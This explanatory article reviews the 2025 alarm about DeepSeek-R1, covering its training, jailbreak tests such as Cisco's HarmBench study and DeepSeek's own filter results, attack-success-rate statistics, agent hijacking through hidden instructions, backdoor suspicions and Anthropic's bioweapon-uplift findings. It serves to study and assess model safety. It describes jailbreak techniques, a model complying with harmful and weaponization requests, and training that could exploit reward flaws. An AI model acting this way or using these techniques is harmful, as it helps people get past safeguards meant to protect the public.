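# The DeepSeek-R1 Safety Alarm of 2025 and What Followed

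## DeepSeek-R1 and the claims made about it in early 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. It came close in performance to o1, the American company OpenAI's leading reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price, and anyone could download it. Within weeks, security firms, rival developers, regulators and human rights groups issued warnings about it. Some said that R1 would answer requests that AI models should refuse, and others said that it sent users' data to China or repeated the Chinese government's line. People tended to group these warnings under the name "DeepSeek", although they concern different things and some could be true while others are false.

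### The model and its release

A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI had introduced the type with a preview of o1 in September 2024. In the company's technical report on its own version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an existing general model, and giving it problems whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format, and the training procedure then compared it with the rest of its group:

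advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This prototype, R1-Zero, wrote poorly and mixed Chinese with English. To turn it into a usable product, the team added example conversations and a last round of training that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. To score harmlessness, they trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on such rewards could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

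The finished R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them to process each fragment of text. It is far too large to run on a laptop, so DeepSeek also published six distilled models, smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families that it had trained to imitate R1. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) rated the two largest on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. It also announced the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output.

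| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics, % | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems, % | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science, % | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts, % | 30.1 | 47.0 |

These figures come from DeepSeek, which took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, offers a more independent check. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

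The price was the larger surprise. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sent to o1 and $60 per million that it produced. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, roughly a twenty-seventh as much. Many investors had assumed that leading AI required enormous spending on chips. On Monday 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* ranks this as the largest one-day loss for any US company. Meyer (2025), in Fortune magazine, put the total fall in US stocks at over $1 trillion and thought that the Trump administration had been as unprepared as the investors. According to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025), President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call" for American companies. Senator John Cornyn, however, called the open model "good news",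 according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thought that the markets had misread the event. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that R1 fit that trend. To him, the new development was that a Chinese company had matched it. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that sum covers only the work done on top of the base model. R1 still mattered politically, because American officials had been used to thinking that near-frontier models came from a handful of American companies.

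### Refusals, jailbreaks and safeguards

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run them on their own machines. People often call such models "open source", but nobody can read the weights line by line as a programmer reads source code. Amodei described them to ChinaTalk as "just a bunch of numbers". The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

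Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, perhaps by wrapping the request in a story or an odd format. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gives a harmless example. DeepSeek's chatbot changed the subject when a user asked what happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. When the user instead asked about "Tank Man", the protester who stood before a column of tanks there, and told the chatbot to use special characters, it answered accurately.

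A model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is a model-level safeguard. It is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model starts with it, but it may not last. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of their paper that the journal Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that further training can undo a public model's protections.

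A system-level safeguard, by contrast, is a filter or monitor that a company runs around the model in a hosted service. Guo and colleagues describe DeepSeek's in a later revision of their report. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, together with eleven written standards. These cover topics such as weapons, hacking and self-harm, and compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". If V3 judges that the answer breaks a standard, the service can withdraw it. The downloaded weights do not include this safeguard, so the researchers advise any developer who offers R1 to the public to build a similar one.

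Developers usually want both sorts of protection. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, an assessment by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes "defence-in-depth", a strategy of combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards added in training.

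### The app, the service and the weights

Much of the confusion in early 2025 came from the name, which covered at least three things.

*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025) dates the launch of DeepSeek's phone app to 10 January 2025, ten days before R1's release, and by the 27th it was the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. The app sends what the user types to the hosted service, which is R1 running on DeepSeek's own computers behind DeepSeek's filter, and does not contain the model itself. People can also reach the service through a website, and programmers can connect their own software to it. R1's weights are files that anyone can download from a public repository and run without any contact with DeepSeek.

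Storage of data in China is a risk of using DeepSeek's app or service. In its privacy policies of May 2024 and February 2026, DeepSeek told users that it keeps their information on servers in the People's Republic of China (DeepSeek, 2024, 2026). Someone who runs the weights on a private machine sends nothing there, as the legal scholar Théodore Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question*. When another company connects its software to DeepSeek's service, the prompts still go to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek leaves it to that company to tell its users what happens to their data.

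The filter is also absent from a downloaded copy. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) asked the online R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it began to write an account of the 1989 massacre. The text then vanished, and a message that the question was beyond its scope appeared instead. The model could write the answer, so something outside the model must have removed it. Meyer then ran a distilled version with eight billion parameters on a laptop, and it answered questions about the massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs.

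The same laptop copy did refuse to answer one question, whether the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had done any bad things, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump. No DeepSeek server was involved, so the refusal must have come from the weights and would occur on any machine running the model. The copy was a distilled model rather than R1 itself, and a single question cannot show whether the refusal came from R1 or from the smaller model used to make the copy. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove such refusals with further training. The American search company Perplexity soon did so, and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the version it published, which no longer avoided topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

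### What the critics claimed

Seven claims made up the alarm. Several of the critics who made them had a commercial interest, because the security firms sell protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that R1 undercut. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek in warnings to US* notes that neither developer mentioned this threat to its business when it wrote to the US government. These interests are a good reason to look closely at how each critic reached its conclusions, though they do not make the warnings false.

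The fastest-spreading claim was that R1 does not refuse harmful requests. The security firm KELA reported in January 2025 that an old jailbreak still worked on it, and on 31 January researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania announced that in their test R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, also reported successful jailbreaks. These findings concern R1's safeguards, which is a separate matter from how useful its answers would be to a criminal.

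Amodei came closer to claiming that R1's answers would help people who want to build weapons. In early February he told ChinaTalk that in Anthropic's tests R1 had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He did not think existing models were dangerous in this way, but expected that they might become so within a year or two. Anthropic raised the matter again in March, in its submission on the US government's planned AI Action Plan. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model compared with the other means they have. A model can provide very little uplift even if it answers every question about a pathogen.

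The user is the danger in both of these claims, but the victim in the claim that outsiders can easily hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. An agent is a model with access to tools such as email or a web browser. Agent hijacking means that instructions hidden in an email, document or web page turn the agent against its user's task. These instructions could, for example, tell it to forward the user's passwords. Christakis lists the security firm WithSecure among those who tested R1 early on for weakness against such instructions. The claim took its full form only in the autumn of 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

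Journalists and rights groups were mostly concerned with politics. Michael Caster of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, told Meyer in late January that DeepSeek's censorship matched what Baidu, another Chinese company, had built into its chatbot. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* makes the stronger charge that R1 spreads the government's narratives, and cites one user's finding that a local copy repeated propaganda. The difference matters because readers may well miss a slanted answer, even though they notice when a chatbot changes the subject.

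The suspicion of backdoors was the hardest to assess. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain word or date. OpenAI came close to alleging one in its own AI Action Plan submission in March. According to The Decoder's summary, the company called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that China's ruling party could force it to sabotage vital infrastructure and other sensitive systems. OpenAI's argument rested on what Beijing could order, which might include planting hidden triggers in the weights, but also tampering with the hosted service, which would not require a backdoor.

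Regulators focused on data. Italy's data protection authority banned the service within days, and its Lithuanian counterpart, the SDPI, advised residents to be careful with the app because institutions in other countries might gain access to what users typed. OpenAI said that Chinese rules oblige DeepSeek to share user data with the state. In January, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories and access keys open to anyone on the internet, which would have been a breach regardless of where the servers were.

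The last claim was a forecast that criminals and hostile states would use R1. KELA pointed to criminals, since the output it had obtained included password-stealing malware and instructions for ransomware. Amodei worried about states, though more about what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI in general than with R1 in particular. DeepSeek's own researchers also acknowledged the risk, with Guo and colleagues writing that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical. Only documented misuse can confirm the forecast, meaning harmful use of an identified model, reported with evidence such as logs, code or account records.

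## What the jailbreak tests measured

The charge that R1 refuses nothing rests largely on one figure, the 100% attack success rate in the test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. An attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with when attacked. It depends on the requests, the attack, the number of attempts allowed, and who or what judges the answers. Academics and DeepSeek itself tested R1 in other ways and got rates from 4% to 86%.

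### The Cisco test

The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that a model ought to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *HarmBench* (2024) because researchers had been testing attacks in ways that made results hard to compare, and they used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists HarmBench's seven categories as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench also comes with a classifier, a model trained to judge answers roughly as people would. Every behaviour counts equally, so a request for copyrighted song lyrics counts as much as one about a chemical weapon.

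The Cisco team came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought in 2024. They drew 50 of the 400 behaviours at random and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. Cisco defined the success rate as the percentage of behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", so a behaviour counted after one success, however many earlier attempts had failed. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

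The tests used 50 harmful requests, and the program looked for a way past the model's refusal of each one. Some news reports described this unclearly. Dyos, for example, wrote that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, which sounds like a fixed list of tricks.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which makes results easier to reproduce. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* wrongly took this setting to mean that the models were following their guardrails as strictly as possible. A Microsoft team tried 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures and found that the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).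 DeepSeek's researchers avoid temperature 0 when they measure R1's abilities because they found that it makes long reasoning repetitive.

Cisco tested six models with 50 requests each. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Model | Developer | Jailbroken, out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
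| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 14.6–40.3% |

ITPro gives 26% for both Claude and o1-preview, but the Claude figure must be a mistake. ITPro also puts Claude's rate at 87.5% for cybercrime and about 26% for the other categories. Those rates would fit seven of eight cybercrime requests and 11 of the remaining 42, for a total of 18 of 50, or 36%. This matches SecurityWeek, which gives 36% as the lowest rate for any model other than o1.

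R1 failed equally in every category. Claude's results varied far more by category, and it complied with hacking requests about as often as GPT-4o complied with requests of all kinds.

### How much fifty requests can show

Fifty successes in 50 do not establish that the true rate is 100%. If an attack succeeds on a proportion *p* of all requests of this kind, the chance that it succeeds on 50 in a row is *p*⁵⁰. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%:

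*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

A model that withstood about one attack in 14 could therefore still have produced Cisco's result.

The gap between R1 and Llama is only two requests. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large between two equally vulnerable models. Out of 100 attacks on the pair, 98 succeeded, and the two failures would both fall on the same model, whichever it was, with probability

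2 × C(50,2) ÷ C(100,2) ≈ 0.49

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Chance alone would produce such a gap about half the time. For R1 and GPT-4o, all seven failures fell on GPT-4o, and the same calculation gives about 0.01. That difference is probably real.

Fisher's test treats the two models' results as independent samples. Cisco appears to have given every model the same 50 requests, in which case a paired test is more suitable. That test uses only the requests on which the two models differed. R1 failed on all 50, so these are the two that Llama resisted in one comparison and the seven that GPT-4o resisted in the other. The p-values are 0.50 for Llama and 0.016 for GPT-4o, so the conclusions stay the same.

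All this concerns only chance variation. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about validity, or whether a rate measures what people take it to measure. They imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Adding more patients would not fix that comparison, and they find that researchers often make the same mistake with attack success rates.

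The number of attempts is a common way to go wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They also tested Llama 2, a small, older Meta model, on 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The model refused all 50 when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, a simple search for refusal phrases counted the model as broken on all 50, and a stricter judge counted it as broken on 25.

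Cisco's post gives no limit on attempts. Its 100% success rate is good evidence that a persistent attacker with the right software could get past R1's refusals, but much weaker evidence of how R1 responds when someone simply asks for something harmful.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's own researchers later compared single-message attacks with attacks that run over a whole conversation (Conley and Chang, 2026). The models ranked differently on the two kinds of attack, and the researchers concluded that the success rate of single-message attacks alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

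### Asking directly and attacking

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović and colleagues tested direct requests and attacks separately. They gave four open-weight models 200 HarmBench requests, first as written and then with jailbreaks that R1 had composed. They used Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text, to judge the answers.

When the researchers asked directly, R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of the requests. The rate was 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, which shares R1's base. Two much smaller models had lower rates, 13.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Under jailbreak attacks, most of these differences disappeared. The rates rose to 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 73.0% for Gemma and 76.0% for Llama.

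R1 does have some safeguards of its own, but they are patchy. The category percentages correspond to harmful answers on 20 of 34 misinformation requests, 17 of 40 on cybercrime, and 13 of 28 on chemical and biological weapons or drugs, but only one of 19 on harassment. In the chemical and biological category, R1 did worse than DeepSeek's own V3, which gave only one harmful answer.

In this experiment, R1 stood out only when testers made harmful requests directly, without a jailbreak. This is arguably the more serious weakness, since a direct request takes no skill. Models have also improved most on direct requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which collects direct-request results for 81 models, now marks the benchmark as saturated. That normally means the best models' scores are too close to the top to distinguish between them.

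Comparisons with OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as a test version of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and that R1's were more severe. However, OpenAI's system rejected 44.8% of the test inputs as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so some of the gap must come from OpenAI's filter rather than the model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found a large gap between R1 and o3-mini, both on ordinary safety questions and under attack.

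The choice of attack also matters a good deal. R1's May 2025 update scored 39.6% under the jailbreaks in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), but US government testers at NIST got 94% from the same update a few months later, compared with 8% for American models.

### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published no safety results when it released R1. It published them with the Nature paper of September 2025, and the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives them in full. These results deserve particular attention because DeepSeek had a strong incentive to make its model look good and could test the model with and without its filter.

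The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from violent crime to professional ethics, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. The team then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran them again.

| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
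|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's figure of 85.9% largely supports Cisco's result. Cisco's program could search for a jailbreak that worked, while DeepSeek attached jailbreak templates at random, so one would expect DeepSeek's rate to be somewhat lower. Cisco did not say whether it ran R1's weights itself or used DeepSeek's service. If DeepSeek's filter already worked in January as it did in these tests, it almost certainly was not screening Cisco's attacks.

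Guo and colleagues conclude that R1 without the filter has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct requests and for their test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. The results for other companies' models reflect any outside filters those companies used, which puts R1 at a disadvantage. But V3 was also tested without a filter, and R1 did far worse than V3.

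The researchers are also too generous when they write that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That description fits only the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in their comparison.

The filter was very effective in these tests, but it also made the service refuse more often. Refusals of direct questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, and under jailbreaks the filtered service refused 87.3% of the time. DeepSeek designed both the filter and the questions, so the filter might work less well against attackers the company had not anticipated.

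On HarmBench, without jailbreaks, the unfiltered R1 got a safety score of 35.0%, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o1. With the filter, it scored 89.3%. The researchers attributed the low score to copyright, since R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. Copyright can explain only part of the result, because Marjanović and colleagues found harmful answers to 30% of requests in a test that had no copyright category.

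R1's visible reasoning accounts for another part. When DeepSeek's team scored only the final answer, R1's result rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. Evidently R1 sometimes wrote harmful material while working out an acceptable answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* likewise found the reasoning more worrying than the final answers. A user who runs the weights can read all of the reasoning, so it seems right to count it.

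### Was R1 uniquely unsafe, and was cheap training the reason?

Gizmodo called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone this type of testing. That matches Cisco's ranking but leaves out how close the runner-up, Llama 3.1, was. Futurism did point out that Llama had failed almost as badly. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", though Llama resisted two requests out of 50.

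The comparison with Llama matters most because Llama 3.1 405B is also an open-weight model, which Meta released in July 2024. Six months before R1, anyone with the hardware could already run a large model that would comply under attack. R1 was probably easier to jailbreak than most leading models of its day, and DeepSeek's comparison with V3 suggests that it was weak even by the company's own standards. But open-weight models with poor safeguards already existed, and R1 was a more capable one.

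Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's "claimed cost-efficient training methods", meaning reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chains of reasoning, and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro noted that no direct evidence linked these methods to the result. Cisco's test could not have provided any, because the six models differed in size, developer, training data and safety work. Llama, which Meta trained at great expense and without R1's reasoning method, scored almost the same as R1, while o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the test, was the hardest to jailbreak.

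The best evidence about why R1 was less safe comes from comparing it with V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. R1 did worse than V3 on direct requests in both the academic test and DeepSeek's own. Under DeepSeek's jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3. Low cost cannot explain the difference, because both models were cheap by American standards. Since they share a base model, whatever went wrong must have happened in the later training.

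*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* also found that a distilled reasoning model was less safe than the safety-trained model DeepSeek had started from. Teaching a model to reason seems to weaken its refusals unless the developer works to restore them. DeepSeek did little to restore them, rewarding harmlessness only in the last 400 steps of R1's final round. Marjanović and colleagues called R1's results "unsurprising" for this reason. If this explanation is right, R1 was unsafe because DeepSeek put little effort into safety, and a developer with the same budget could have put in more.

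In the summary of its post, Cisco recommends that companies use "third-party guardrails". It had a commercial interest in this advice, and the post later names AI Defense, a Cisco product whose testing method resembles the study's. The advice was still sound, because an outside filter cut the rate of unsafe answers under attack from 85.9% to 4.3% in DeepSeek's own test. But DeepSeek has published the instructions behind its filter, so a company can build much of this protection without buying a product.

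### What an attack success rate leaves out

None of these tests established whether R1's answers were correct. Cisco reported that every request obtained an "affirmative answer", meaning that R1 complied. Human checkers can confirm compliance without knowing whether the chemistry in an answer would work, and Cisco published none of the answers. R1 is also not especially reliable on obscure facts, and it scored low on SimpleQA, which tests them.

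The way answers are judged can greatly change a jailbreak score. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, none of them R1, and scored the answers in three ways. One kind of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. It ranked first by one method and last by the other. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

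Cisco's human checks should have caught such crude failures. But even the stricter judge did not check whether answers were correct, so it would have passed detailed, confident instructions that were wrong.

Cisco's DJ Sampath told Wired, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that jailbreaks become "a big deal" once companies build models into important systems, because they increase liability and business risk. A bank whose chatbot explains how to make explosives has a problem even if the instructions don't work. A company in that position can reasonably treat Cisco's figure as a warning not to deploy R1 without a filter.

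Whether the material is available elsewhere matters much more if the worry is that R1 will help people do harm. Song lyrics and much of the other material that a model must withhold to pass HarmBench are already on many websites. None of these studies compared R1's answers with what a person could find through a search engine or in a textbook.

The rate also doesn't reflect how capable a model is. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found that the better a model reasons, the more harmful its answers to unsafe questions can be. Two models that comply with nearly every request may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and R1 could be more dangerous than Llama 3.1 even though their scores are almost equal. To find out, testers would have to measure uplift, which is how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm.

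## Answering weapons questions and helping to build a weapon

The most serious warning about R1 was that it might help someone make a biological weapon. The main evidence came from Anthropic, whose testers found that R1 rarely refused to answer questions about such weapons. Anthropic also reported that R1 was not good enough at biology to create a new danger, but news stories gave this much less prominence. Both findings can be true, because a model that answers questions about weapons may still give little help in building one.

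### What uplift means

To measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model, researchers set the same task for people with the model and people without it, and compare how many succeed:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Many researchers instead divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it, so 1 means no uplift and 2 means the model doubles the chance of success.

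Suppose 100 beginners try to repair an old clock with a printed manual and the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also have a chatbot that answers every question but only repeats the manual. Again 20 succeed, so the chatbot's uplift is zero. A third group of 100 has the same resources as the first, plus a chatbot that refuses seven questions in ten but explains a tricky step that the manual leaves out. If 35 of them succeed, that chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.75.

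A refusal test would rank the useless chatbot as the more dangerous of the two. BioTIER, a refusal test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has this limitation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test counts even a wrong answer as a failure to refuse.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may get more uplift from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

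### What Anthropic reported about R1

Anthropic gave its first public account in a ChinaTalk interview in early February 2025. Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks" against giving out information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find on Google or in textbooks. He gave no figures, but called the model's result "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He said they might become so "later this year, perhaps next year", meaning by the end of 2026.

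A month later, in its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. This was a weaker claim than the earlier "absolutely no blocks". The company also wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". It was more concerned about its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development.

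In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a committee of the House of Representatives about a test of R1-0528, the May update of R1. According to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning. It refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

If the results are treated as independent samples, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.015 and 0.03 for these differences, so R1-0528 probably refuses less often than Claude. But the Claude models also answered about half of the questions, only just reaching the 50% refusal rate that Clark said Anthropic expects on such dangerous material.

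He also reported scores on a set of tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens:

| Model | Released | Approximate score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

In these tests, the models that refused least were also the least capable. Clark mentioned one exception, on the hardest questions from one weaponization test, where R1 did better than the newest Claude models and both companies' models did better than human experts. He did not explain why or say how the test scored refusals, so Claude may have lost points by refusing.

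In September, Clark repeated the refusal figures in written replies to members of Congress, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). He concluded that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", but still thought that models like R1-0528 could make an attacker's work easier by giving help that a properly safeguarded model would refuse.

Anthropic held throughout that R1 was too willing to answer weapons questions but not yet capable enough to be a serious danger. The exception was Amodei's remark that it had "absolutely no blocks", which was an exaggeration if he meant that the model never refused.

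### How the caveat faded

News sites emphasized that R1 answered weapons questions. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’* puts Amodei's harshest phrase in its headline and opens with the claim that DeepSeek had produced rare information about bioweapons. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) also leads with "the worst" and "no blocks". Nerdschalk's story covers what Amodei said about current models, but only after the alarming quotation and a headline saying that DeepSeek had "failed" a critical safety test.

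These quotations are all accurate, but Amodei had stated the concern and the caveat together. A reader who saw only the headline would probably conclude that R1 could already help people make weapons.

The claim also became stronger in Congress. In a written question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens said that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". The Claude 4 models had refused about half of them, according to Anthropic's figures. Clark included these figures in his reply but did not point out that they contradicted her statement.

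### How far to trust the tests

Besides competing with DeepSeek, Anthropic wanted the US government to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Amodei argued for this in the interview where he criticised R1, and called for a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The company asked for controls on the H20 again in its March submission. When Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was, Clark moved from the biology results to keeping DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needs. Such restrictions would help Anthropic commercially even if R1 posed no biological risk.

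Outsiders cannot check the tests either, because Anthropic has not published the questions. They do not know how hard the information was to find or exactly what counted as a refusal. Clark defended the secrecy by saying that developers could otherwise game the tests. Publishing the questions could also help someone trying to weaponize a pathogen.

Other AI companies share this problem. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Many descriptions of the tests had so little detail that Ho and Berg could "do little more than take what the labs say on trust". They worried that companies would understate the risks of their own models. A company testing a competitor's model has an incentive to overstate the risks.

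Even so, there are good reasons to believe the broad findings. Marjanović and colleagues, who had no stake in the matter, also found that R1 answered many direct requests in this area. Anthropic said, against its own interests, that R1 lacked dangerous capabilities and that its own model was making worrying progress. It would not have added these caveats if it simply wanted to frighten the White House. The exact refusal rates deserve less confidence because they come from 24 unpublished questions.

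Ho and Berg found no sign that DeepSeek had released any information about biological-risk testing.

### From an answer to an attack

The argument that a model like R1 is dangerous runs roughly as follows:

1. The model answers questions about biological weapons.
2. Its answers are accurate and hard to find elsewhere.
3. Missing knowledge is what stops would-be attackers.
4. So the model makes an attack more likely.

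There is little doubt that R1 answers weapons questions. The main objection to the alarm is that models with better safeguards often answer them too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let novices use leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for biology problems with possible military uses. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, as Gounder (2026) describes in *Anthropic report*. R1's answers therefore gave an attacker less of an advantage than the headlines implied.

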